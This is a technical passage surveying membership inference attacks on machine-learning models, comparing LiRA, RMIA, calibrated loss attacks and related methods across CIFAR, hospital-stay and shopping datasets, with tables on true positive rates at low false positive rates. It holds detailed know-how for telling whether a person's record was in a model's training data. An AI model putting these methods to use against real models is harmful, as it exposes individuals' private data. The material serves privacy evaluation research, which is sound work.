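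The normal curves in this example are invented, but Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive real ones for linear regression. They assume normally distributed features and noise. When the training set is large, training on a record multiplies its loss, in distribution, by roughly

((n − p) / (n − p + h))²

Here n is the number of training records, p is the number of features, and h is the record's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are. When n − p is 100, training on a record lowers its loss by about 2% if h is 1 and by 36% if h is 25.

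For any one record, the best test in this setting is a threshold on the loss. But the right threshold and the test's accuracy depend on the record's leverage (h) and its "structural error", the distance between its outcome and the true relationship. Training on a record lowers its loss by approximately 2 × (structural error)² × h / (n − p) on average. Records with unusual features and a poor fit are therefore the most exposed, and the observed loss alone isn't enough to identify them.

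### Evidence that records differ

The argument depends on real records differing as much as the two photographs do. Carlini and colleagues checked this by training 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotting the losses of individual images, separately for models that had and had not trained on them. The images differed in two ways, neither of which determined the other. Some already had a low loss in models that had not trained on them, while others had a high one. Some were also easy to fit, so training on them brought the loss close to zero, while others kept a fairly high loss after training.

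With such a mixture, a very low loss may mean only that the image is easy, which is why the loss threshold was right just 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Its TPR was no better than random guessing at any FPR below 20%. A high loss is more informative because almost no member has one after training, so a single threshold can identify non-members much better than members.

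Carlini and colleagues also added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they divided the gap between the mean IN and OUT losses by the sum of the two standard deviations. On this measure, the hard photograph above would score 2 and the easy one 0.5. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images clustered close to zero. Correctly labelled images from another source scored somewhat higher, CIFAR-100 images with random labels higher still, and CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels highest. Most of the gain from a per-record test therefore comes from a minority of unusual records.

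To measure the benefit, Watson and colleagues subtracted each record's loss under a single shadow model from its loss under the target. The table compares the loss attack with and without this calibration. "Altered" means the developer also trained on altered copies of the images.

| Data | AUC, plain loss | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, plain loss | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.542 | 0.648 | 61.7% | 61.8% |
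| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 0.603 | 0.690 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, altered | 0.812 | 0.844 | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 54.2% | 54.5% |

Calibration raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on every dataset in the table except unaltered CIFAR-100. Watson and colleagues describe calibrated attacks as at least as accurate as the uncalibrated ones in almost all settings, but calibration lowered this attack's accuracy by more than five points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that a single shadow model gives a noisy estimate of a record's usual loss. If the plain loss already separates members from non-members well, subtracting a noisy estimate can make the separation worse.

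Calibration also changes which mistakes the attack makes. Watson and colleagues show this with the attack that guesses "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly. Their calibrated version also requires that a shadow model misclassify the record. For a target that is 94.6% accurate on training images and 74.0% on new ones, the original attack flags 94.6% of members and 74.0% of non-members. The calibrated one would flag about 21% to 23% of members, and in their CIFAR experiments it wrongly flagged roughly 8% to 12% of non-members. Detections fall slightly more than false alarms do, so the attack's accuracy drops, but a larger share of its flags are correct.

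Calibration also requires a suitable score. When the score was the log of the highest probability, which ignores the true label, calibration lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.852 to 0.707. If a shadow model is confidently wrong about a member and the target is confidently right, their scores are nearly equal, and subtracting one from the other hides the difference between the models.

Ye and colleagues explain the gaps between attacks by how much the attacker leaves uncertain. An attack with one threshold for all records has to allow for every record and every model the challenger could have drawn. Fixing the record or the model removes some of that variation, so the losses of non-members become less spread out and an unusually low loss stands out more. They tested this on models trained on 5,000 shopping records. The TPRs below are for 500 members:

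| Attack | What the threshold depends on | TPR at about 5% FPR | TPR at about 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack S | The record's class | 6.6% | 57.6% |
| Attack P | The target model | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| Attack R | The record | 20.4% | 73.0% |
| Attack D | The record and the target model | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| Leave-one-out | The record and all other training records | 81.6% | 96.8% |

At an FPR of 5%, one threshold per class was barely better than guessing, and one threshold per record identified three times as many members. Attack S uses a loss threshold in place of Shokri and colleagues' classifier, so this comparison leaves out anything a neural network might have gained from the full output vector. The advantage is that Attacks S and R use the same loss and kind of test, and differ mainly in what they pool.

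The leave-one-out attack is impractical for an outsider, who would need to know every record in the target's training set except the one being tested. Its lead over Attack R suggests that even a per-record test loses information by averaging. Attack R averages over all the training sets the target might have had, just as a classifier averages over records. Attack D distills the target, which is meant to reduce the uncertainty about its training set, but the results are mixed at these rates.

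The attacks also caught different records. Ye and colleagues attacked 50 target models at an FPR of 30% and looked for records with consistent results. Attack R caught about 450 training records that Attacks S and P both usually missed, while the reverse was true for about 125. The records that only Attack R caught generally had higher losses, like the hard photograph in the example. They were also the most exposed, as measured by the leave-one-out attack, while those that only S and P caught were less exposed.

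*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, a more recent paper, tests per-record calibration without shadow models. The attacker queries the target on images that resemble the tested one but were not in the target's training set, and uses the mean and variance of those scores, instead of scores from OUT models, in the offline LiRA formula. The attack trains no extra models, yet it clearly beat an existing attack without per-record calibration and came much closer to attacks with shadow models. The experiment favours it, though, because the tested images had deliberately wrong labels, which makes them unusually easy to detect. The result for the version with generated images is also the best from several generator settings.

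In an early comparison, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that per-record thresholds helped on artificial data but barely helped on a small CIFAR-10 network. In the artificial test, the "model" was the average of about half of 100 points in 2,000 dimensions. The right threshold for a point there grows with its distance from the true mean, and using it separated members from non-members better than a single threshold did. On the CIFAR-10 network, per-record thresholds had an accuracy of 77.6% and a single threshold had 77.1%. Both beat the 73.9% that Shokri and colleagues had reported for their classifier.

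Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that the training images vary so much that each image's threshold is hard to estimate well, and they found that the estimates clustered around one value. Their measure probably also understated the benefit, since this attack had an advantage only at low false positive rates in Carlini and colleagues' later tests.

### Does the output vector already reveal difficulty?

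An attack network may receive 100 probabilities and the class label, not just one score. The target model might give small probabilities to "deer" and "dog" for a blurred image of a horse but not for a clear one, and the attack network could learn to use these as signs of difficulty. Pooling records would then lose nothing if all records with the same class and output vector also had the same likelihood ratio.

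*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) finds that attackers who receive the full vector are generally more effective than those who receive only the probability of the true label. Both kinds of attacker already use a ratio for the specific record, so the result shows that the full vector adds to a per-record test, but not that it can replace one.

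A single rule may also be unable to judge a record's difficulty from the target model's output, because difficulty shows most clearly in models that have not trained on the record. Training pushes the output for a member towards one large probability and many tiny ones, which tends to erase the signs of difficulty in the records the attacker wants to find. The target's output for a hard photograph it has memorised can look just like its output for an easy one.

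The measurements mostly support testing each record separately. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, the attack classifier received the label and the raw score for every class, yet at an FPR of 0.1% it did clearly worse than mean subtraction, which uses only a record's loss and the average of that loss among OUT models. They also tried adjusting the loss by class, expecting some classes to be harder than others. This raised the AUC by 2% on both CIFAR datasets but did not improve accuracy or the TPR at low FPR.

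The objection is stronger if the attacker cares about accuracy, because the same classifier beat mean subtraction on that measure. The vector and label may therefore make up for some of the missing information about typical records, but they did little to identify the few records that an attacker can be sure about.

### Whether the loss is enough

Sablayrolles and colleagues' theory suggests that the full vector should not matter at all. Their result has two parts. The first holds for any training method with some randomness. If λ is the share of candidate records that are members, the probability that record z was a member, given the model's parameters θ, is the average of

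σ( log(likelihood ratio of θ with and without z) + log(λ / (1 − λ)) )

over everything the attacker doesn't know about the other records. Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). When λ is one half and the other records are known, this equals LR/(1 + LR), the same value an ideal classifier returns.

The second part is the formula (τ(z) − ℓ)/T for the log of the ratio, which depends on an exponential assumption about training. If that assumption holds, the output vector and the parameters give no information about membership beyond the loss ℓ.

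This supports using the loss as the statistic, but not using one threshold for every record. The optimal rule gives each record its own threshold τ(z), so a single threshold is optimal only if we also assume that τ is the same for all records. Ye and colleagues also derive a single loss threshold for a randomly chosen record and model, but they say explicitly that it is not guaranteed to be optimal, because its assumptions may fail in practice.

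Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption about training. It suits a special procedure that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, but developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of steps that do not shrink to zero. Suri and colleagues derive a different distribution for that method, in which the best membership score depends on the record's gradient and the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters, as well as on the loss itself. An attacker therefore needs the parameters to compute the score. In simple settings, their attack based on this score beat leading attacks that use shadow models.

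The derivation by Suri and colleagues has its own assumptions, including that removing a single record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest loss that training can reach. They expect this to hold unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are the records that membership inference exposes most. The theory on both sides is therefore weakest for the records that are easiest to attack.

Even so, an attack built on the loss formula works well. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, estimate the threshold term from shadow models, and their attack, BASE, matched or beat LiRA and RMIA at a lower cost. When T is 1, the formula simplifies to

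τ(z) − ℓ = log( target's confidence on z / average confidence of the shadow models on z )

The fraction is the same comparison that RMIA makes for each record before ranking it against the population. Lassila and colleagues prove that the online versions of the two attacks rank records identically for one setting of RMIA's parameter γ. A Bayesian formula and a hypothesis test therefore lead to the same score, which compares the target model's confidence on a record with other models' confidence on the same record.

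## Low false positive rates, score scaling and fitted distributions

Comparing each record with its own shadow-model scores accounts for only part of LiRA's lead. On CIFAR-10, the midpoint threshold of Sablayrolles and colleagues makes that comparison and catches 1.7% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, while LiRA catches 8.4%. The rest of the difference comes from how LiRA scales the scores, the distribution it fits to them and the altered copies of each record it queries. Attack classifiers are also at a disadvantage because their training does little to rank the few most suspicious records correctly.

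### What the training of an attack classifier rewards

Attackers usually train an attack network to minimise average cross-entropy over all examples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this would recover the likelihood ratio everywhere, including for the rarest outputs. With limited data and capacity, the network can't match the ratio everywhere, and errors on a few records barely change the average loss.

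Suppose a test set has 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. An FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms, so the 25 highest-scoring non-members determine the threshold. Suppose 500 outputs show a pattern that only members produce, and another 2,500 show a pattern that comes from members 90% of the time. A network that distinguishes the two patterns can flag all 500 outputs with the first pattern and a tenth of those with the second, catching 725 members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 2.9%. A network that gives all 3,000 outputs the same score can flag only a tenth of them, catching 275 members, a TPR of 1.1%.

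Merging the two patterns raises the average cross-entropy by only about 0.001, compared with the 0.69 that random guessing gives. It doesn't change the balanced accuracy, because both networks give all 3,000 outputs a membership probability above one half. A researcher who tunes the network on either measure would have almost no reason to prefer the one that keeps the patterns separate.

Ye and colleagues make the related complaint that attacks using shadow training produce a single rule that tries to maximise the TPR plus the share of non-members correctly identified, and that the attacker cannot choose a particular FPR. An attacker can partly fix this by running the attack network on the shadow models' non-members and placing the cutoff where only 0.1% of them score above it, but moving the cutoff does not change how the network ranks the records. In Shokri and colleagues' shopping experiment,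 200 of the 200,000 non-member vectors would lie above such a cutoff, or about two for each of the 100 attack networks.

For years, high false positive rates (FPRs) were easy to miss. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Rezaei and Liu objected that papers reported accuracy, precision and recall but not how often the attacks wrongly flagged non-members. Carlini and colleagues calculated FPRs between 3% and 40% from published precision and recall figures.

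*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) comes closest to designing a classifier-based attack to raise few false alarms. Its method trains a binary attack classifier on shadow-model outputs and adds a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of non-members among the flagged records. The procedure wraps around existing attacks, so it limits their errors but does not train the classifier to rank the top records better.

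### Adding LiRA's components one at a time

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of LiRA contributes by starting with the plain loss attack and adding one component at a time. The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10. The middle column builds up to offline LiRA and the last column to online LiRA.

| Component added | One threshold for all records | Per record, OUT models only | Per record, IN and OUT models |
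|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-record threshold | – | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Logit scaling | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Fitted normal distribution | – | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Altered copies of the image | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

Without a per-record threshold, neither scaling nor extra queries raises the attack's true positive rate (TPR) above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With a per-record threshold, the gains differ between the offline and online attacks. Logit scaling nearly quadruples the offline attack's TPR, and fitting a normal distribution then adds nothing. In the online attack, scaling alone adds almost nothing, but scaling and the normal fit together more than triple the TPR. In a training set of 25,000 images, they increase the number of members the online attack detects from 425 to 1,400, and also querying altered copies of each image increases it to 2,100.

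Most of the benefit of querying altered copies of an image comes from the first copy. Querying the original image alone gives the online attack a TPR of 5.6%. Adding its mirror image raises this to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted copies raises it to 8.4%. At an FPR of 0.001%, the TPRs are 1.0%, 1.8% and 2.2%.

The same experiment on other data gives a less tidy picture. These are the online results:

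| Component added | CIFAR-100 | Texas hospital stays | Shopping records | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-record threshold | 7.4% | 14.9% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Logit scaling | 2.8% | 8.4% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Fitted normal distribution | 24.1% | 33.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Altered copies | 27.6% | – | – | – |

Logit scaling alone made the online attack worse on three of the four datasets. Carlini and colleagues report that fitting a normal distribution without logit scaling often hurt too, so an attacker needs both. The table therefore can't show how much each contributes, because whichever is added second appears to produce the whole improvement.

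In the offline attack, scaling alone helped on CIFAR-100 (from 5.2% to 14.7%) and on the Texas data (from 8.8% to 19.0%). Neither component helped on the shopping records, where the rate went from 1.5% to 1.3% and then to 1.4%.

### Why the scale of the score matters

Mean subtraction scores an example by subtracting the target model's loss from the average OUT loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the score cannot exceed the average OUT loss, which limits what an attacker can learn from it. Suppose models that did not train on a clear photograph typically give it a confidence of 0.97. Its average OUT loss is about 0.03, so it scores at most about 0.03, even if the target's confidence is 0.999999. A blurred photograph that typically gets a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.69 if the target's confidence is only 0.6.

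On the logit scale, the clear photograph gains 10.3, from 3.5 to 13.8, while the blurred one gains only 1.3. The logit therefore preserves differences among very high confidences, and training pushes members' confidences into that range.

Scaling also magnifies differences unrelated to membership. A record whose logit varies widely from model to model can land far above its average by chance, which probably explains why scaling hurt the online attack when the attacker ignored the spread. A member whose IN mean is 4 above its OUT mean scores 4 on average if the attacker subtracts the OUT mean, but only 2 if the attacker subtracts the midpoint of the two means. A non-member whose logit has the same mean whether or not the model trained on it, and a standard deviation of 1.5, scores above 4 about 0.4% of the time and above 2 about 9% of the time. The midpoint score therefore needs a correction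 for spread more than mean subtraction does, and the fitted normal supplies one.

To compute the logit accurately, the attacker also has to add up the probabilities of the other classes instead of subtracting the confidence from 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a confidence of 0.99999999 rounds to 1 and the subtraction gives zero. Adding a tiny constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero but gives every such record nearly the same score. The sum preserves the differences between these records because computers can store very small numbers accurately.

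Rounding may also explain the small change from 0.0% to 0.1% in the single-threshold column. The logit increases with the confidence, so with exact arithmetic a single threshold on either would flag the same records.

Carlini and colleagues ran their attack with several statistics, including the confidence, the loss and both versions of the logit. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 68% and 72% for all of them, but their TPRs at low FPR differed by orders of magnitude. Adding the size of the gradient, which requires access to the model's parameters, raised the AUC but did not help at low FPR.

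### Extrapolating beyond the observed scores

An attack that judges each record separately has fewer scores to work with than a classifier that pools records. With 256 shadow models, the attacker has only 128 OUT scores for a given record, so an exact test can't reach an FPR below about 0.8%. Reaching 0.1% would take 1,000 OUT models, and 0.001% would take 100,000.

LiRA avoids this by fitting a curve to all the scores and reading the tail off it. For a normal distribution, the 0.1% point lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean and the 0.001% point lies 4.26 above it. The highest of 128 scores is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so both thresholds are extrapolations.

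Ye and colleagues extrapolate by smoothing the observed losses. Long and colleagues instead fit cubic splines, flexible curves that Carlini and colleagues say easily overfit and extrapolate poorly. Carlini and colleagues also say their normal fit matches Ye and colleagues' results with 400 times fewer models, while Ye and colleagues report a higher AUC than LiRA and a comparable TPR at low FPR. Both may be right, since a smoothed empirical test can do well if the attacker can train enough models.

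Extrapolation makes the attack sensitive to small errors in the fit. With 128 scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 6%. If it is 6% too small, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1% gives about 0.19%, and one meant to give 0.001% gives about 0.003%. The shape of the distribution matters more. Suppose the scores follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. Even with the correct mean and standard deviation, the 0.1% threshold would wrongly flag about 0.5% of non-members.

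### How well a normal curve fits

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that LiRA's test is the most powerful only if the scores are normally distributed. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, checked whether they are on 12 combinations of data and network, using 254 shadow models and 1,000 records for each. For each record, he ran a standard normality test that rejects about 5% of truly normal samples.

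For a Wide ResNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected normality for about 6% of records, about the rate expected by chance. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rejected normality for 74% of the IN distributions but only 11% of the OUT distributions. For one network trained on location check-ins, it rejected normality for 85% of the IN distributions.

Attacks that assume normality still performed best at moderate and large numbers of shadow models. Brännvall suggests this is because the target's score usually falls in the middle of the distribution, where the normal curve fits well. That can't fully explain the attacks' success on members that LiRA flags with confidence, because those members' scores lie far out in the tail of their OUT distribution. The attacks may also benefit from large departures from normality being less common among OUT scores. The normality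 test rejected at most 27% of OUT distributions in ten of the 12 combinations, but it stayed below that level for IN distributions in only seven.

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) tests the same assumption by sorting records into three groups, from most to least normal. Its attack, which also uses fitted normal distributions, weakens gradually from one group to the next but does not collapse.

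A badly chosen distribution weakens the attack much more. Brännvall compared four distributions using 64 shadow models, fitting a normal to the logit, an exponential and a gamma to the loss, and a beta to the confidence. The first four numeric columns give the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Data | Normal | Exponential | Gamma | Beta | Range of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.651–0.720 |
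| CIFAR-100 | 36.1% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 33.0% | 0.883–0.908 |
| CINIC-10 | 17.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 0.738–0.756 |
| Location check-ins | 35.5% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 11.2% | 0.852–0.929 |
| Shopping records | 5.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.566–0.649 |
| Texas hospital stays | 35.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 15.1% | 0.785–0.895 |

The attack that fitted a normal distribution to the logit did best on every dataset, both in AUC and in true positive rate at 1% FPR. On CIFAR-10, the other three attacks were barely better than guessing at 1% FPR, although their AUCs were at most 0.07 lower. The attacks differ in both the statistic and the fitted distribution, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

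With only eight shadow models, a version of LiRA that used a t-distribution instead of a normal one had the best AUC on 11 of the 12 combinations, but did not have the best TPR at 1% FPR on any of them. The t-distribution's heavier tails make extreme scores less surprising, so the attack has more trouble separating the strongest evidence from merely strong evidence.

### Uneven error rates and noisy measurements

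A measured TPR at 0.1% FPR can also be misleading. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual practice of pooling many records' LiRA scores and choosing one cutoff for all of them. The pooled FPR is then the average of the records' own FPRs, which can differ widely.

In the mixed population of photographs from the previous section, hard photographs have OUT and IN means of −1 and 3, and easy ones have means of 3 and 4. A single likelihood-ratio cutoff with an average FPR of 0.1% gives the hard photographs an FPR of about 0.2% and the easy ones about 0.003%, and it catches 43% of members. If the attacker instead sets a separate cutoff for each photograph, so that each has an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is 42%. The difference is small here, but Jälkö and colleagues found that pooling records overstated the average per-record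 TPR in all their experiments.

Offline LiRA avoids the problem because it measures each score in standard deviations above that record's OUT mean. If the OUT scores are normal, every record has the same FPR at any given cutoff. But this test is not the most powerful one when a record's IN and OUT variances differ.

Jälkö and colleagues also describe a bias that comes from drawing every training set from the same fixed pool of data. These sets overlap more than independent samples would, so the models vary too little. If each set contains half the pool, the variance from the choice of data is about half what it should be. For the easy photograph, halving the whole variance would raise the AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 and the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 1.8% to 4.7%. In practice the bias is smaller, because some of the variance comes from randomness in training, which the pool does not affect.

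Carlini and colleagues drew their training sets this way, so their absolute figures are probably somewhat high. How this affects LiRA's lead over the attack classifier is unclear, because they tested both on the same models.

Chance adds further uncertainty. When 25 non-members score above the threshold, the true FPR could easily be 20% higher or lower than the measured one. At an FPR of 0.001%, 25,000 non-members would produce an average of only 0.25 false positives. Carlini and colleagues ran each attack ten times, but even ten runs of that size would produce only two or three. *LeakBoost* (2026) therefore also reports the partial AUC, the area under the low-FPR part of the ROC curve, as a more stable measure.

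### Whether better tuning would rescue the classifier

Part of the gap could come from badly chosen layers or learning rates. Song and Mittal give this explanation for weak neural-network attacks in their introduction, but they do not test it by retuning a network.

Some of their results fit the explanation. A network given the output vector and the class could in principle learn any per-class confidence threshold, so if it scores 67.7% on CIFAR-100 and a confidence threshold scores 73.7%, something must have gone wrong in its training or its training data. The gap was smaller when Song and Mittal trained the networks themselves, following Nasr and colleagues' design. On images of tumour tissue, the network scored 70.5% and the best simple rule 72.6%, and on photographs of cars they scored 63.1% and 63.7%. In *Membership-Doctor*, a network did slightly better, so these networks are not always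 poorly trained.

Song and Mittal also tested whether an attack network's output can serve as the probability that a record is a member. They grouped shopping records by the network's output and compared the output with the actual share of members in each group. The typical error was about 0.25. When they instead estimated the probability from the distribution of modified entropy in each class, the error was 0.05 to 0.09. They attribute the network's larger error to its training goal, which pushes outputs towards 0 and 1. That explanation seems incomplete, because the same goal should lead a well-trained network to the true probabilities. Overfitting is a more likely cause.

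Even with the better-calibrated estimate, tuning did not produce a low FPR, because the rule was the same for every record in a class. On the undefended shopping model, the estimate gave no member a membership probability of 0.8 or higher. On the undefended Texas model, the strictest possible threshold, 1, caught 21.2% of members with a precision of 85.4%, which implies an FPR of about 3.6%.

No study seems to have tuned an attack network's design, learning rate or loss function to identify more members at a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues' network identified 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% FPR, and tuning might raise that figure. But tuning can't make the network outperform the best rule that uses the same inputs, and those inputs don't include other models' scores on the tested record.

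### Training a classifier on the same scores

The ablation breaks LiRA into components but doesn't test a classifier that uses them. It therefore can't show how well a trained network would do with LiRA's inputs, or how much of LiRA's advantage comes from its fitted distributions rather than from the information they summarise.

Brännvall's attack, ELSA, trains a separate logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, for each record, using that record's scores from the shadow models, labelled "in" or "out". If the features are the logit and its square, the regression can represent any boundary that LiRA's two normal curves can produce. ELSA learns this boundary directly instead of estimating the curves first, as LiRA does.

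With 64 shadow models, this version of ELSA had an AUC 0.003 to 0.020 below LiRA's on all six datasets. Adding features did not close the gap. Each regression had only about 32 examples of each kind, and assuming that scores are normally distributed makes better use of so few examples. The gap in AUC is small, but AUC is a poor measure of performance at low false positive rates, where the choice of fitted distribution made the largest difference.

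## How many shadow models each attack needs, and how well they must match

ELSA's regressions each learned from only about 32 examples of each kind, because a shadow model supplies just one score per record. Every attack that judges records separately has this problem. If the attacker trains K shadow models on random halves of a dataset, each record gets about K/2 IN scores and K/2 OUT scores. An attack classifier has far more data because it pools the records. Eight shadow models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, give it 480,000 labelled outputs, while LiRA gets about four IN scores and four OUT scores per image from the same models. This is why Salem and colleagues saw no significant change between one shadow model and ten, while LiRA needs dozens.

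### Estimating a variance from four scores

Four scores are typically enough to estimate a record's mean score to within about half a standard deviation, but they give a much poorer estimate of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance LiRA computes from four of them is between 0.05 and 2.3 times the true value 95% of the time. With 32 scores, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 1.5 times the true value.

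Variance estimates that are too low do the most harm. Suppose the estimated OUT variance for a record is a tenth of the true one. If the record is a non-member, its score will be at least one true standard deviation above its OUT mean about 16% of the time. LiRA would place such a score at least 3.2 estimated standard deviations above the mean, which should happen less than once in 1,000 times. An ordinary non-member then ranks among the likeliest members. A false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% allows only 25 false positives among 25,000 non-members, so a few dozen such errors are enough to reach the limit.

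"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced LiRA, found that on CIFAR-10 the attack's true positive rate (TPR) at 0.1% FPR improved little beyond 64 shadow models and dropped quickly with fewer. To reduce this drop, the paper proposes estimating separate means for each record but only one IN variance and one OUT variance for the whole dataset. This global variance works better with fewer than 64 models, while per-record variances work slightly better with more. With 1,024 models, using the global variance lowers the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9%.

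The released LiRA code switches automatically between per-record and global variances, and Brännvall measured how much this helps. With eight shadow models and per-record variances, LiRA's TPR at 1% FPR was 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 8.6% on CIFAR-100, both for Wide ResNets. The released version, which uses the global variance with eight shadow models, reached 9.2% and 29.4%. It did better on all 12 combinations of data and network he tested, usually by a factor of two to four.

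### Four levels from RMIA to LiRA

RMIA avoids the problem by not estimating variances at all. Brännvall places it and LiRA at opposite ends of a scale that counts how many numbers the attacker estimates for each record. The scale starts from LiRA's log ratio when the IN and OUT variances are equal:

(μ_in − μ_out)/σ² × (s − midpoint of the two means)

He calls the four levels BASE1 to BASE4, after the BASE attack of Lassila and colleagues:

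- **BASE4** estimates four numbers, a mean and a variance for the record's IN scores and for its OUT scores. This is LiRA with per-record variances.
- **BASE3** estimates three, the two means and one variance that the IN and OUT scores share. Its score is the formula above.
- **BASE2** estimates only the two means and gives every record the same variance. A constant variance does not affect the ranking, so the score becomes (μ_in − μ_out) × (s − midpoint).
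- **BASE1** estimates one number, the centre of all the record's shadow scores, IN and OUT together. Its score is s − centre.

BASE1 drops the first factor of the formula. This is correct if the gap between a record's two means is proportional to its variance, since the factor is then the same for every record. The two photographs used earlier break that assumption because their variances are equal but the hard one has a gap of 4 and the easy one a gap of 1. A given distance from the midpoint is therefore four times as strong evidence for the hard photograph, but BASE1 weighs it the same for both. If s is the log of the confidence and the centre is the log of the average confidence, BASE1 is the attack of Lassila and colleagues, which matches online RMIA with γ = 1.

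Brännvall ran all four levels on his 12 combinations, repeating each experiment with 32 different target models. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for four of the combinations. The Location and Texas networks have three layers.

| Data | Shadow models | BASE1 (RMIA) | BASE2 | BASE3 | BASE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| | 64 | 11.1% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
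| | 254 | 11.3% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 8 | 29.4% | 28.3% | 22.3% | 8.6% |
| | 64 | 32.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 36.2% |
| | 254 | 33.0% | 35.4% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Location check-ins | 8 | 22.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 11.0% |
| | 64 | 27.4% | 37.8% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| | 254 | 28.6% | 38.7% | 42.1% | 45.2% |
| Texas hospital stays | 8 | 20.2% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 6.5% |
| | 64 | 25.3% | 23.2% | 30.6% | 30.5% |
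| | 254 | 26.1% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

With eight shadow models, BASE4 came last on all 12 combinations, while BASE1 and BASE2 each led on six. With 254 shadow models, BASE4 led on eight combinations and BASE3 on the other four. The order reverses at around 32 to 64 models. RMIA gains little from extra models because eight are already enough to estimate a single average fairly accurately.

At low FPRs, the ranking of the four levels fitted this pattern on all 12 combinations, both with eight models and with 254. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) did not clearly follow the pattern on four combinations with eight models and on one with 254.

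Brännvall recommends simple attacks such as RMIA when shadow models are few and LiRA when they are plentiful. The reversal is a reason not to estimate per-record variances from a few models, but a much weaker reason to prefer RMIA to LiRA as people actually run it. With eight shadow models, the released LiRA caught more members at 1% FPR than RMIA did on eight of the 12 combinations and tied on another. On those same eight, it also beat every level of the scale. Because it uses a global variance, it is close to BASE2, which keeps the two means that RMIA merges.

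RMIA has an advantage offline, when the attacker cannot train on the tested record. With 64 shadow models, moving from online to offline lowered TPR at 1% FPR by an average of 5.0 points for LiRA and 1.3 for RMIA, though LiRA still identified more members offline (21.6% versus 18.0%). With eight models, RMIA had a slightly higher offline AUC (0.763 versus 0.755).

A weak signal favours simple attacks, as does having few shadow models. Brännvall retrained models on four of the datasets with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise. RMIA had the best AUC on one of the four datasets without noise, and on all four at the highest noise level, even with 64 shadow models. Every attack was weak at that noise level, though, since none caught more than 1.5% of members at 1% FPR.

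### Blending the two variances

The released LiRA code changes its behaviour abruptly. With 31 scores of each kind, it ignores a record's own variance, and with 32 it ignores everyone else's. Brännvall's attack BaVarIA replaces the switch with a gradual blend. It is a Bayesian method, meaning that it starts from a prior assumption, here that the record's variance is close to the global one, and revises it as scores come in. If a record has n scores of one kind and their variance is v, the revised estimate is roughly

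(2 × global variance + n × v) / (n + 2)

The prior has the same weight as two extra scores. If the global variance is 9 and the record's own variance is 1, the estimate is 3.7 with four scores, 1.5 with 32 and 1.1 with 127. A further term raises the estimate for records whose mean is far from the dataset's average.

The version of BaVarIA that keeps LiRA's normal curves improves most on LiRA just below the switch. At 32 shadow models, its TPR at 1% FPR averaged 1.8 points higher than LiRA's. At 64, it beat LiRA on all 12 combinations, but by less than one point each time, and the two attacks converge with more models. At eight, it didn't help reliably, and LiRA had the highest TPR on seven combinations, including one tie.

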